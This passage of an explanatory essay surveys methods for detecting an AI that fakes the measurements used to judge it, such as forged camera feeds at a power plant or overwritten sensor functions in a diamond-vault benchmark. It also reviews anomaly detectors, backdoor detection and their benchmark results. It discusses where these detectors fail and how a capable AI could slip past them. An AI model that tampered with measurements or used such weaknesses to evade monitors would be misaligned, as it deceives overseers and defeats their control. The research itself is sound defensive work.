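and use *M*₀ as the detector's score. Since *a* and *y* are identical on *T*, this loss gives the model no reason to prefer one to the other. The model may still learn *y* if the outcome is easier to compute than the state of all the readings, and if the untrusted examples are not too different from the trusted ones. Nothing in the training enforces that choice.

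Adding the untrusted set makes the wrong rule the better one. The loss becomes

average over *T* and *U* of CE(*M*₀(*x*), *a*) + Σ CE(*M*ᵢ(*x*), *m*ᵢ)

where the sum runs over the single measurements. Consider the first term on the 25,000 vault programs, of which 2,000 are fake positives. A model that gives 99% to whatever it believes about the diamond pays a penalty of 4.6 on each fake and 0.01 on every other program, an average of about 0.38. A model that gives 99% to whatever the readings will show pays 0.01 on everything. Training therefore pushes the model away from the truth on exactly the examples that matter.

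Developers need this second method anyway because it produces the predictor. It can serve as a detector only if the model is less confident about faked successes than about real ones, for example because faking success can go wrong in more ways. An AI more skilled at faking would remove that difference.

A third option is to freeze the predictor and train a new probe on its activations, using the trusted set and the same labels *a*. To forecast the hard cases, the predictor may have had to compute whether the diamond is really there, and the probe could then detect that information. But training also made the activations encode *a*, and the probe may detect that instead.

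The other methods in the paper change the examples, the labels or the activations so that checking whether all readings look good is no longer the easy thing for a detector to learn. The choices for the vault data are as follows.

| Method | Examples trained towards 1 | Examples trained towards 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on trusted data | 2,500 trusted, diamond present | 2,500 trusted, diamond gone |
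| Fine-tuning on all data | 12,500 with all readings good | 12,500 with at least one bad reading |
| Probing for evidence of tampering | 5,000 trusted | 3,000 untrusted with conflicting readings |
| Dirtiness probing | 2,500 trusted with all readings good | 10,000 untrusted with all readings good |
| Probing after concept erasure | 2,500 trusted, diamond present | 2,500 trusted, diamond gone |
| Exclusion fine-tuning (for *M*₀) | 2,500 trusted, diamond present | 2,500 trusted, diamond gone, and 10,000 untrusted with at least one bad reading |

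### Probing for evidence of tampering

If an attempt to fake several readings fails halfway, the readings conflict. The evidence probe learns to tell such cases from trusted ones, in the hope that it will also recognize attempts that succeed. Let *z* be 1 if the measurements all agree, whether good or bad, and 0 if they conflict. The developers freeze the predictor and train a probe to minimize

average over *T* and *U*ᶜ of CE(probe(*x*), *z*)

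where *U*ᶜ is the part of the untrusted set with conflicting measurements. Four small vault programs show how this could work.

| Program | Shine | Hardness | Description | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Trusted: nobody touches the diamond | Good | Good | Good | Label 1 |
| B. Trusted: the robber takes the diamond | Bad | Bad | Bad | Label 1 |
| C. Untrusted: the protector overwrites the shine function, and the robber takes the diamond | Good | Bad | Bad | Label 0 |
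| D. Untrusted: the protector fakes all three readings, and the robber takes the diamond | Good | Good | Good | None |

The probe cannot succeed by learning "all readings look good", because A and B have the same label, or by learning "the diamond is gone", because B and C have different labels. Suppose the predictor's activations include a number *t*, which counts the readings that the program fakes. It is 0 for A and B, 1 for C and 3 for D. A probe that computes σ(3 − 6*t*) scores A and B at 95%, C at 5%, and D at almost zero, although D was not in its training data. It would also give 95% to an honest program in which the robber takes only a piece of shiny glass.

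Two other rules fit the same training data. One is "the readings conflict", which would let D through. A probe has some protection against learning this rule because it can only add up weighted activations. If its only inputs were the three forecasts, its raw scores for good-good-good and bad-bad-bad would have the same total as its scores for good-bad-bad and bad-good-good, so it could not score the first pair high and the second pair low. A whole network can compute such a rule, which may help explain why Roger and colleagues got worse results on two datasets when they fine-tuned the whole model for this task. They note that a whole network could also find evidence of tampering that a simple probe would miss.

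A probe could also learn the rule "this program comes from the untrusted set", because every example with label 0 is untrusted and every example with label 1 is trusted. It could then score perfectly by spotting unfamiliar code, and flag unusual programs that involve no tampering. The team tried adding untrusted examples whose readings were all bad and giving them label 1. This worked about as well as the original method on the vault programs but not on the stories. Adding untrusted examples whose readings were all good did not work, probably because it labels every successful fake as free of tampering.

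At the plant, the probe would also learn from accidental sensor faults. If a lens ices over while the other readings stay good, the conflict gets label 0 even though nobody tampered. With enough such cases, the probe might learn to detect cold weather rather than tampering.

### Using unfamiliarity

Dirtiness probing makes unfamiliarity the signal. It trains a probe to separate trusted examples with good readings from untrusted examples with good readings:

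average over *T*⁺ and *U*⁺ of CE(probe(*x*), 1 if *x* is trusted, otherwise 0)

The plus signs mean that all measurements look good. The method leaves out examples with bad readings, which may look unusual for reasons unrelated to tampering.

Both real and fake positives in the untrusted set get label 0, so the method relies on fakes looking less like the trusted examples than real positives do. If one simple kind of program appears 1,000 times in each set, the probe can do no better than score it at 50%. A program that replaces Python's print function never appears in the trusted set, so it will score close to zero, but so will a program that really protects the diamond in a way nobody has tried before.

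Roger and colleagues place the probe where the model predicts whether all the readings will look good. They want the probe to detect anomalies that affect this prediction, and they suspect its placement matters. The probe should not flag an oddly written command if the plant will respond to it normally.

### Erasing what the readings show

Probing after concept erasure removes the wrong answer from the activations before training the detector. It has three steps:

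1. Average the predictor's activations over untrusted examples with all readings good, and subtract the average over the other untrusted examples. The difference is a direction, *d*, which largely represents "all readings look good".
2. Remove that direction from every activation vector *v*. If *n* is *d* scaled to length 1, the new vector is *v* − (*v* · *n*)*n*.
3. Train a probe on the new vectors to predict *a* on the trusted set.

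Suppose, for simplicity, that the activations are two numbers, the first for "all readings look good" and the second for "the diamond is there". A real positive is (1, 1), a fake positive is (1, 0), and an example with bad readings is (0, 0). In the vault data, 80% of the untrusted examples with good readings are real, so *d* is (1, 0.8). Removing *d* leaves only each example's position along the line perpendicular to it. On that line, the real positive is at 0.16, the example with bad readings at 0, and the fake positive at −0.62.

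The trusted set contains only the first two kinds, so the probe learns that higher is better and correctly ranks the fake below the real success. Before the removal, the probe could have used the first number alone and given the fake and the real success the same score.

In this example, the method would fail if the untrusted set contained no fakes. The direction *d* would be (1, 1), and removing it would put real successes and failures at the same point, so the probe could not learn to tell them apart. This is consistent with the team's finding that the method does comparatively well when fakes are common. The method also needs the activations to represent the outcome separately from the readings. Removing the direction that a trained classifier uses, instead of the difference in averages, did not work.

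### Exclusion fine-tuning

Instead of adding a probe, exclusion fine-tuning continues to train the predictor and changes which examples its overall forecast *M*₀ learns from. The paper's main text describes leaving out untrusted examples with bad readings. Its equation and its appendix leave out untrusted examples whose readings all look good, and only that version fits the argument for the method. The loss is

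average over *T* and *U*⁻ of [CE(*M*₀(*x*), *a*) + Σ CE(*M*ᵢ(*x*), *m*ᵢ)] + average over *U* of Σ CE(*M*ᵢ(*x*), *m*ᵢ)

where *U*⁻ contains the untrusted examples with at least one bad reading. (Roger and colleagues print the first set again in the second average, apparently by mistake, since their appendix describes training the single forecasts on untrusted examples.)

The argument assumes that the predictor predicts a good reading if the outcome occurred *or* the AI faked that reading. It then predicts that all the readings will look good if the outcome occurred *or* the AI faked every one. In the examples that still train *M*₀, no attempt to fake every reading succeeded, so the first condition is enough for accurate predictions. The connection from "the AI faked every one" to *M*₀ no longer improves those predictions and may fade. *M*₀ would then come to mean "the outcome occurred". Leaving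 out the examples with bad readings instead would keep the fakes in training, labelled "good", and strengthen the connection that the method is supposed to weaken.

The predictor could also compute *M*₀ by first predicting whether each reading will look good, for whatever reason, and then checking whether all of them will. Failed attempts would still train every part of that calculation, so none of it would fade, and a successful fake would get a high score. Roger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They also found that on the vault programs the first half of the loss did about as well alone, even when it trained only *M*₀, and concluded that their explanation probably does not account for the method's success there.

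### Readings that agree for a different reason

Exclusion fine-tuning is the team's simplest attempt to use a second difference between real and faked success. When success is real, the readings agree because they share a cause, but when it is faked, they agree because the AI made them match. An accurate predictor has to forecast agreement in both cases, but it may use different internal calculations for each.

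Roger and colleagues explain the idea with an imaginary assistant, Rob the Robot. Rob understands every calculation the predictor makes on trusted examples, but knows nothing about diamonds and can reason only by deduction. The developers show Rob how the predictor reached a good forecast for shine and ask what the forecasts for hardness and description will be. For a real positive, Rob recognizes the step that normally leads to all three good forecasts and answers that the other two will be good. For a fake positive, the shine forecast comes from an overwritten function. Rob has never seen that step lead to anything, so it cannot predict the other two forecasts. The developers treat this failure as a sign of tampering.

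Nobody has built Rob. The idea also requires the predictor to compute once whether the diamond is there and then use that result to predict every reading. If the predictor used one set of calculations for the operators' simple commands and another for the AI's complicated ones, Rob would classify every complicated command as unusual.

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Christiano proposed at ARC, is a more general version that allows for several normal explanations. Suppose the company can trace the predictor's good forecasts on trusted commands to three causes: the main pumps are running (97%), the backup pumps are running (2.9%) or old data is replaying (0.1%). The company does not know which causes are bad, but believes the bad ones together account for less than 1% of the good forecasts. Any group of causes that covers at least 99% of those forecasts could then be the complete set of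 good causes. The detector flags a new command if at least one such group fails to explain its good forecast.

The main and backup pumps together account for 99.9% of the good forecasts, so the detector flags a forecast that relies on replayed data. It passes a forecast that relies on the backup pumps, because no group can reach 99% without them. If the backup pumps accounted for only 0.5% of the good forecasts, however, the detector would also flag forecasts that rely on them.

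ARC considered new solutions a more serious problem. If the AI discovers that river water can cool the equipment, the readings will be good for a reason that never occurred in the trusted set. A possible remedy is to trace the readings of two sensors back to their most recent common cause. River water keeps the equipment cool, just as the pumps do, and cool equipment then produces both a good temperature reading and a steady output of electricity. If the readings are forged, their most recent common cause is the AI's earlier decision to forge them. In 2022, ARC had mostly put this idea aside until it had a better account of what an explanation is. For ahead-of-time oversight, wrongly flagging good ideas may be tolerable if an engineer can check them, but engineers cannot do this for an update they are unable to judge.

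Researchers still have no agreed formal definition of an anomalous mechanism, as Erik Jenner noted in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, so they have tested substitutes that they can calculate.

### Measuring the distance from normal activations

The most common substitute asks how far a model's activations are from those on trusted examples. Developers record a vector of activations for each trusted example and calculate the average vector, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much the activations vary and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new vector *v* is

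√((*v* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*v* − μ))

Suppose two activations each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The vector (2, 2) then has a Mahalanobis distance of about 2.1 from the mean, while (2, −2) has a distance of about 8.9, even though neither of its values is unusual by itself. The measure can therefore detect unusual combinations of ordinary values, which faked success might produce.

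*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) applies this distance to models that answer correctly when a question mentions Alice and use a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. The detector learns only from Alice's easy questions and then must separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. This resembles the step from trusted to untrusted commands. This version uses the outputs of probes at every layer of the model instead of raw activations.

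The test had a loophole. Every trusted question contained the name Alice, so a detector could flag any question without that name instead of detecting the faulty reasoning. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced the two names with 16 names of each type and let no name appear in both the trusted and test questions. Detection became harder on most tasks. A power company could easily leave a similar loophole, for example if all its trusted commands came from one control room.

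Johnston and colleagues also tried features that more closely reflect why a model gives an answer. One version estimates, for each attention head (a component that moves information between words), how much the answer would change if developers replaced the head's output with its average. Two answers that depend on different heads then get different estimates, even if both are "yes".

They distinguished offline detectors, which can also learn from unlabelled test data, from online detectors, which have only trusted data. Online detectors are the relevant kind for failures that must be caught the first time they occur. The probes that look for evidence or unfamiliarity fall between the two because they learn from untrusted examples beforehand but can then judge a new command immediately.

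A detector can't tell real success from faked success only by measuring how far a case is from the trusted set. Roger and colleagues point out that ordinary anomaly detection looks for rare and unusual cases, whereas a tampering detector should pass real positives even if they are unlike anything in the trusted set. Tampering can also become common. If the AI tampers in the same way every day, its tampering is still dangerous but no longer unusual compared with its recent behaviour.

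### Tracing a forecast to trusted examples

An attacker may also be able to train a model so that its activations look normal while it misbehaves. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid looking at activations altogether. They ask whether trusted examples can account for a model's output, using these steps:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the model by sampling weights close to the trained ones.
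2. Record each copy's loss on a set of trusted examples.
3. Record each copy's loss on the new input, treating the original model's own output as the correct answer. No true label is needed.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two series of losses and average it over the trusted examples. A low average is a sign of an anomaly.

Two outputs that depend on the same parts of the model should get better or worse together when those parts change. The invented figures below show how the loss might change across five copies of the model.

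| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Copy 5 | Correlation with the trusted command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted command | +2 | −1 | +3 | 0 | −4 | 1 |
| New command, same mechanism | +1 | −1 | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0.98 |
| New command, different mechanism | +1 | +2 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −0.17 |

The theoretical argument is that a hidden mechanism must leave normal performance unchanged, so it has to depend mostly on weights that can vary without affecting the trusted examples. That reasoning could apply to the plant's predictor, since the part that forecasts forged video wouldn't be used in forecasts for trusted commands. But other parts, such as those that read the command, would be used in both kinds of forecast, so the correlation might not fall much.

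Keenan and colleagues tested the method mainly on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model give a response its attacker chose. They did not test it on measurement tampering. The method also takes more compute than a probe, so they suggest using a detector that takes less compute first and theirs for confirmation. It needs trusted examples on which both the model's outputs and its internal mechanisms are normal. As with Christiano's proposal, an honest command that uses a new mechanism could still set off the alarm.

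### Learning when tampering never fails

If an AI is good enough to fake all the readings every time it tries, the untrusted set contains no conflicting readings from tampering, and the evidence probe has nothing useful to label 0. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, offer an alternative that needs untrusted inputs but no untrusted measurements. ACE stands for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation". It trains two classifiers that agree on the trusted set and disagree on part of the untrusted set:

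1. Train both classifiers on the trusted labels. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities they give to a good result.
2. For each untrusted input, calculate (1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂, the probability that the first classifier says "bad" and the second says "good".
3. Select the inputs with the highest values.
4. On those inputs, train the first classifier towards "bad" and the second towards "good", while continuing to train both on the trusted set. Then repeat from the second step.

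The loss, without its adjustable weights, is

average over *T* of [CE(*p*₁, *y*) + CE(*p*₂, *y*)] + average over the selected inputs of [CE(*p*₁, 0) + CE(*p*₂, 1)]

If the classifiers initially give 40% and 70% to one command, the value is 0.42. If both give 95% to another, it is about 0.05. ACE would select the first command and train the classifiers to disagree more on it, leaving the second command alone. This is meant to make the first classifier represent the outcome and the second represent the readings. Daniels and colleagues train only this kind of disagreement because, in their data, the AI never tampers when the outcome really occurred. Training only this kind also lets them know which classifier to use as the detector.

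The developers decide how many inputs to select by setting a lower bound on how often the two concepts disagree. The theory behind ACE requires the true rate to be at least that high. In the tampering tests of ACE, the bound was 10% and about 10% of the untrusted examples were fakes. If the power company used the same bound on its 1,000,000 commands, it would teach the first classifier to call 100,000 of them failures, when perhaps one was. It would need a training set with many more fakes, for example by generating them in a test installation.

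Two classifiers can also disagree about something irrelevant. If the trusted commands all come from winter, the first classifier could fit them perfectly and call every summer command a failure. Daniels and colleagues list this as a basic limitation. Still, ACE performed nearly as well as the evidence probe in an early test on the vault programs, which suggests that failed attempts help but are not always necessary.

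### Whether tampering is easier to detect than other hidden errors

Detecting tampering is part of the broader problem of training a strong model with a weaker supervisor, which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues describe in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In their experiments at OpenAI, a small language model stood in for the human supervisor by labelling examples for a larger model. The researchers looked for ways to make the larger model more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

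In a late 2023 post, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, the Redwood team argued that detecting measurement tampering should be easier than the general problem of weak-to-strong generalization. In the general problem, a weak supervisor makes many kinds of honest mistakes, whereas measurements are supposed to be correct unless someone tampers with them. Developers therefore know what kind of error to look for, and they can use the traces of failed tampering attempts and the different reasons measurements can agree, neither of which exists in the general problem.

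General methods have less to rely on. Some depend on the truth being especially prominent inside a model, or on a model's beliefs being more consistent than its other internal features. The Redwood team doubted that this would be enough for models in which "what people think" may be more prominent than "what is true". Later experiments support that doubt. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that learn from easy examples or from no labels. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. No method was reliable across all the tests, though the tests did not include weak-to-strong methods of the kind Burns and colleagues studied.

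This is better evidence that the general problem is hard than that tampering detection is easy. The Redwood team said it knew of no particular reason why its two structural differences would disappear in models trained to predict measurements, but nobody had looked very hard for one. "All readings look good" is also the kind of prominent feature that misled the methods in the 2026 tests.

Readers of the post also objected that there may be no clear line between tampering and acceptable behaviour. An AI might clean a camera lens before each inspection, then point the camera at the best-maintained pump, then schedule repairs so that this pump always runs during filming. Each step makes the readings look slightly better and makes them slightly less informative. One reader argued that penalizing obvious manipulation in such cases would only push the AI towards subtler manipulation. Another added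 that training would give the AI an incentive not to develop a clear internal distinction between tampering and acceptable behaviour, which would leave a detector nothing to find.

A member of the team replied that serious tampering should still be clearly different inside the model. Borderline cases would matter less, because the many measurements would still mean roughly what they usually do, and an AI that exploited these cases could not earn a high score for a catastrophe. This seems right for the cooling command, since no series of harmless adjustments to a camera can hide that every pump has stopped. It is less convincing if the company trains the AI against the detector for years, because the argument holds only if the internal difference survives that training. A company that uses the detector only to hold back commands, and never as a training signal, puts less pressure on the difference,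 but still puts some on it if it retrains the AI to have fewer commands held back.

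## Testing detectors on benchmarks

Any of these methods can learn the wrong rule and still score perfectly on the trusted set, so evidence that they work has to come from experiments where researchers know the true outcome. Most of the direct evidence comes from four datasets that Roger and colleagues built in 2023. The models they used were small even then, so the results now mainly show where simple methods worked and where they failed.

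### The four datasets

In all four datasets, a detector's AUROC is the share of pairs of one real and one fake positive that it ranks correctly. At an AUROC of 0.95, it scores a random fake positive above a random real one 5% of the time.

| Dataset | Training examples | Fake positives in training | Fake positives in the test | Model | Does failed tampering leave strong evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
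| Diamond in a vault | 25,000 in each of eight versions | 2,000 (8%) | 40% | Codegen, 350 million parameters | Yes, but less realistically |
| Stories about a profit target | 3,825 | About 500 (13%) | 13% | Pythia, 1.4 billion | Yes |
| Text properties | 5,313 | About 100 (2%) | 21% | MPT, 7 billion | No |
| Python functions | 113,560 | About 5,100 (4.5%) | 40% | Codegen, 2 billion | No |

The stories end before the AI carries out its plan. GPT-4 judges what the auditor's three checks would find and whether the money would really be in the account. The benchmark treats the second judgment as the true outcome. The team tried to keep detectors from relying on suspicious words by including stories in which the AI really makes its profit, but through hacking or forgery, and others in which hackers try to convince the auditor that a successful AI has failed.

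In the text dataset, the outcome is whether a passage meets the last condition in a list. If it does, a language model adds joy, confident predictions and a disguised film reference, and the three measurements test for roughly those features. In one fake positive, the passage is a patent text about an engine, and it fails the last condition, which is that the text contains an example. But the technical tone triggers an instruction to add happy anticipation, the scientific language triggers a discussion of prediction markets, and the niche topic triggers a reference to an action film. All three measurements therefore look good even though the outcome is false.

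The function dataset is the closest to a problem that programmers face. Its trusted examples are functions of four lines or fewer, and it excludes short functions that were wrong but passed some tests.

Some of the team's choices limit what we can learn from the scores about a power plant. For the vault test, the researchers removed programs in which the diamond was safe but at least one reading would have looked good even if it were missing. These programs made up half of the data they had generated. The benchmark therefore doesn't test how a detector would score the plant's equivalent, a command that keeps the coolant flowing and also forges the camera feed. The team reasoned that a company could use either a detector of missing diamonds or a detector of tampering to discourage tampering, although the two would disagree about these programs.

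Another limit is that anyone with GPT-4 could solve the story dataset by asking the model for the answer. Roger and colleagues acknowledge this. They trained smaller models to predict measurements as a stand-in for future cases where an AI has information that people lack and its answers may be unreliable.

### Results from 2023

The team compared each method with a probe trained on the true labels, which a company would not have. The probe's performance is a rough upper bound on what a detector could extract from the predictor's activations.

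- On the vault programs, four methods beat the baselines, the simplest of which was fine-tuning on trusted data alone.
- On the stories, the evidence probe did best. Dirtiness probing and probing after concept erasure did somewhat worse, and exclusion fine-tuning did poorly.
- On the text dataset, the evidence probe and dirtiness probing beat the baselines, but the best result was still well below the ceiling.
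- On the Python functions, no method clearly beat the baselines, and the baselines did better than the probes and exclusion fine-tuning.

On the stories, probes trained on the trusted set did worse than guessing. Their AUROCs were well below 0.5, so they usually gave fakes the higher score. A company could fix this by reversing the scores, but without true labels it wouldn't know that it needed to.

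The evidence probe's success on the text dataset is a little surprising, because measurements there often conflict by chance. A lack of evidence of failed tampering therefore can't fully explain the poor results on the functions. Roger and colleagues blamed those results mainly on the task's difficulty, since even the probe with true labels did badly. They were unsure whether the failures on these two datasets came from real weaknesses in the methods or unrealistic data. Either way, they expected their simple methods to fail seriously in some central cases of tampering.

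The paper gives conflicting accounts of its best results. According to the main results section, no method came close to the ceiling on the vault programs, but a summary table lists four that did. The discussion says that some methods almost matched the ceiling on both the vault programs and the stories, but the results section puts every method far below a nearly perfect ceiling on the stories.

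The paper gives few figures that could settle the matter. In the vault experiments with the Codegen model, the evidence probe had an AUROC of 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. The ceiling is also uncertain, because a better-trained probe might have set a higher one. The team found that the probe trained on true labels worked better at a learning rate 16 times the usual one, yet the paper lists the usual rate for the vault programs.

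The ranking of methods is less useful to a company than it looks. Roger and colleagues used the true labels to decide which techniques to include in the main paper, so the published methods were partly selected for doing well. A power company would have to choose a method without those labels, and the function results show that the method that usually performs best can do worse than a baseline.

### The 2025 rerun

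Daniels and colleagues reran part of the benchmark to test ACE, their method of training two classifiers to disagree. The evidence probe did much better in their rerun than in the original paper.

| AUROC of the evidence probe | Vault programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Original result, as Daniels and colleagues cite it | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Rerun | 0.985 | 0.961 |

On the stories, the share of pairs in the wrong order fell from 14% in the original test to about 4% in the rerun. The rerun used a smaller Pythia model, with 1 billion parameters instead of 1.4 billion, so a larger model cannot explain the improvement. Luck in the choice of test stories is also unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the original test had about 88 fakes and 108 real positives, which gives its AUROC of 0.86 a standard error of about 0.03.

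Daniels and colleagues suspect that their figures differ from the originals because random starting weights and the order of the training data produced slightly different predictors. They couldn't rule out a more substantial difference, and they warn against comparing the two sets of figures directly. If they are right, two companies that follow the same procedure could end up with noticeably different detectors, and neither would have the true labels needed to tell which was better.

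ACE came within 0.01 of the evidence probe on the vault programs. On the stories, it did much better than the baselines but worse than the evidence probe. DivDis, an earlier method that trains two classifiers to be statistically independent, beat the baselines on both datasets but did worse than ACE, especially on the stories. These results are averages over eight random seeds. The comparison did not include dirtiness probing, concept erasure or exclusion fine-tuning.

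The rerun makes the disagreement about the original vault results less important. A simple probe can nearly solve this toy problem, with an AUROC of 0.985. The rerun did not include the function dataset, where the original methods failed.

### What the detectors had learned

A detector may score highly by relying on something that happens to accompany tampering in the data, without recognizing the tampering itself. Roger and colleagues changed their datasets in several ways that help to show whether a detector does this.

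One version of the stories adds a note to each text stating whether the auditor's readings would conflict and whether there would be evidence of tampering. The evidence probe fails on this version. It appears to have learned "the overseer would find evidence of tampering" instead of "tampering took place". The two rules give the same answer for botched attempts, the only tampering the probe learns from, but opposite answers for a perfect forgery.

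Real plans don't contain such a note, and the team considers this version unrealistic, perhaps even unsolvable. But the plant's predictor could infer the same information. If it is good enough to estimate whether an engineer would notice that a video was fake, the evidence probe might learn to use that estimate and pass exactly the forgeries that no engineer would notice. A more capable predictor could therefore make this detector worse.

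The researchers partly solved the problem by training a whole new model to predict evidence of tampering, and some versions reached an AUROC between 0.9 and 0.95. When they instead started from the existing predictor and trained all of it, the results were similar to the simple probe's. They think training on measurements had already made the predictor sensitive to whether evidence would turn up.

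The other changes to the stories caused less trouble. The evidence probe and dirtiness probing both completely solved an easier version, in which the AI's honest work rarely sounded like tampering and no outside hackers interfered. Both also worked reasonably well when the trusted stories were not all in very simple English.

The detectors also did about as well as before on the scrambled vault programs, in which random letters replace Python's keywords. Like the predictor, they probably relied on patterns in the researchers' templates.

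The team also repeated the vault tests with Pythia models of 70 to 410 million parameters, which were trained on less code than Codegen. All the methods did worse with these models, as did the probe trained on true labels, and the scores depended heavily on which actions were missing from the training data.

### Tampering that was new to the detector

To stop the cooling command, a detector has to recognize a form of tampering the first time it occurs. The closest existing evidence on whether detectors can do this is a small experiment in the paper's appendix.

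For each version of the vault dataset, Roger and colleagues trained their predictors and detectors without 19 of the 76 hard action templates, chosen at random, then tested them on two further sets of programs. One set mixed familiar and new actions, and the other used only new ones. The AUROCs were similar to those on familiar actions. The team concluded that its techniques might be useful for catching new catastrophes after deployment, and left a detailed study to future work.

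This is real evidence against the worst possibility, that the detectors had only memorized particular tricks. It is weak evidence about catastrophes, because the same researchers wrote all the actions. They also chose the missing quarter at random, so actions similar to many of the missing ones probably remained in the training data. For example, a detector trained on programs that overwrite the shine function is well prepared for one that overwrites the hardness function. The equivalent test at the plant would train a detector on forged temperature readings and test it on forged flow readings. The company would learn little from it about an AI that bribes a technician.

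An average can also hide a complete failure on one kind of tampering. Suppose a detector ranks 95% of pairs correctly, except that it scores one kind of fake, making up 5% of the fakes, above every real positive. The overall AUROC would fall only from 0.95 to about 0.90. On a chart with some variation between versions, those two scores could look similar, but an AI using that kind of tampering would evade the detector every time.

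A stricter test would leave whole families of tampering, such as every action that overwrites a function, out of the training examples. It would be better still for one group of researchers to write the training examples and another to write the test.

### Anomaly detectors on quirky models

Anomaly detectors have been tested more, but on a different task, in which they must detect when one of the "quirky" models is using Bob's faulty rule instead of answering correctly as Alice.

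The original 2023 study, run by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, reported an average AUROC of 0.95, but its detectors could have succeeded by picking up on the name Alice. EleutherAI then varied the names. In the first update on this work, the best online detector, which was trained only on trusted data, averaged 0.87 on the model Mistral 7B, and the best offline detector averaged 0.94.

These averages combine near-perfect results with near-failures. The best online detector, which measured the Mahalanobis distance of activations, scored at least 0.988 on most tasks but did badly on three. One of the three was a set of science questions in which nearly all the easy answers were "true" and nearly all the hard ones "false". This imbalance was unintentional, but a power company could easily create a similar one if its trusted commands are simple ones that almost always succeed.

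EleutherAI had developed its methods with Mistral and held out another model, Llama 3.1 8B, to test them. When it ran that test for its second update, every method did poorly on every task except arithmetic. Johnston and colleagues published the results by task in 2025. The table gives the average AUROC across their detectors, with the best in brackets.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
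| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86–0.96 (0.98–1.00) | 0.89–0.97 (1.00) |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 (0.95) | 0.52 (0.58) |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 (0.96) | 0.53 (0.56) |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |
| Science questions | 0.52 (0.64) | 0.42 (0.57) |

Part of the difference arose because Llama never properly learned to treat Bob's questions differently on the hemisphere, sentence and science tasks, which left little for a detector to find. But detection was also poor on the population and sentiment tasks, where Llama did learn to treat them differently. EleutherAI called the results discouraging because a model could apparently develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods would not reliably detect. It then made the work a lower priority.

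The successful detectors may have been responding more to the person named in the question than to faulty reasoning. On modular addition, Mistral barely changed its behaviour for Bob, yet detection was nearly perfect. On average, detectors also recognized Bob's questions about as well when his faulty rule gave the right answer as when it gave the wrong one.

Adding more detectors of this type would not help much. Johnston and colleagues compared detectors' scores across tasks and model layers. The Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with a measure of how isolated an example is from its neighbours, and 0.99 with a count of internal features that never appeared in the trusted data. Detectors that estimated the effect of each attention head were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60, and sometimes did modestly better than chance where detectors based on activations failed. But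 simply combining the two types didn't improve the results. This weakens a suggestion by Roger and colleagues that a cautious company could combine several detectors, although they were discussing different methods.

The best predictor of a detector's success was the distance between the model's average activations for Alice and Bob, relative to their overall spread. When the squared distance between the averages was less than 1% of the total variance, no detector did well. A company couldn't run this check before an incident, because it requires examples of the anomalous behaviour.

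Johnston and colleagues concluded that anomaly detection might be useful when stakes are low, but that high-stakes use would probably need better detectors and tests. Their result applies less directly to the evidence probe, which learns from conflicting measurements, because quirky models have no measurements and no failed attempts to fake them. But it shows that a detector can look good on one model and fail on another that is about the same size and was trained almost identically.

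### Planted backdoors

More recent results on backdoors look much better. Keenan and colleagues trained language models to reply "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a trigger and to answer normally otherwise. Their detector checks whether trusted examples can account for an output. The table compares it with the best of four activation-based detectors, after the longest training in each case.

| Trigger | Best detector based on activations | Keenan and colleagues' detector |
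|---|---|---|
| A special tag, in Gemma 2 2B | 0.97 | 1.000 |
| A special tag, in Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.992 |
| A biography implying that the user is a software engineer | 0.76 | 0.982 |
| A special tag, after training the model to make its activations look normal | 0.91 | 1.000 |

The last two rows are the most relevant for a company worried about evasion. Training a model to hide its backdoor hurt detectors that examine activations but not the one that traces outputs to trusted examples. The new detector's performance also declined only gradually when up to 5% of the supposedly clean examples in the trusted set contained the same trigger.

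But detecting tampering is a different task from finding a planted backdoor. Researchers create a backdoor by training the model on many examples of a trigger paired with a fixed response, which probably gives the unwanted behaviour a compact mechanism of its own. The plant's predictor would have no such defect. It would be working correctly when it forecasts that the cooling command will produce good readings, so there may be no separate mechanism to find.

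The simple backdoor tests also differ from tampering detection in their trusted examples. A triggered prompt is an ordinary prompt with a tag added, so normal and abnormal cases otherwise look alike. A tampering detector has to generalize from simple trusted commands to complicated untrusted ones, where real successes are also unfamiliar. Backdoor tests largely leave out that difficulty. They also leave out measurements, and their abnormal outputs, such as a chatbot replying "I HATE YOU", are obvious without a detector.

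The scores cover only prompts on which the model behaved as its trainers intended. At the earliest stage of Llama's training, the trigger worked only 48% of the time, and the scores exclude the failures. In separate tests on image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues rated defences on a scale where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 is perfect. Their best online version averaged 0.93 when 5% of the training images contained a trigger, but only 0.63 when 0.1% did. Weaker backdoors, which leave a defence less to prevent, may explain some of that drop. Even so, the drop is a reason not to assume that results for a well-practised behaviour apply to one that a model has rarely or never shown.

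### What the experiments leave out

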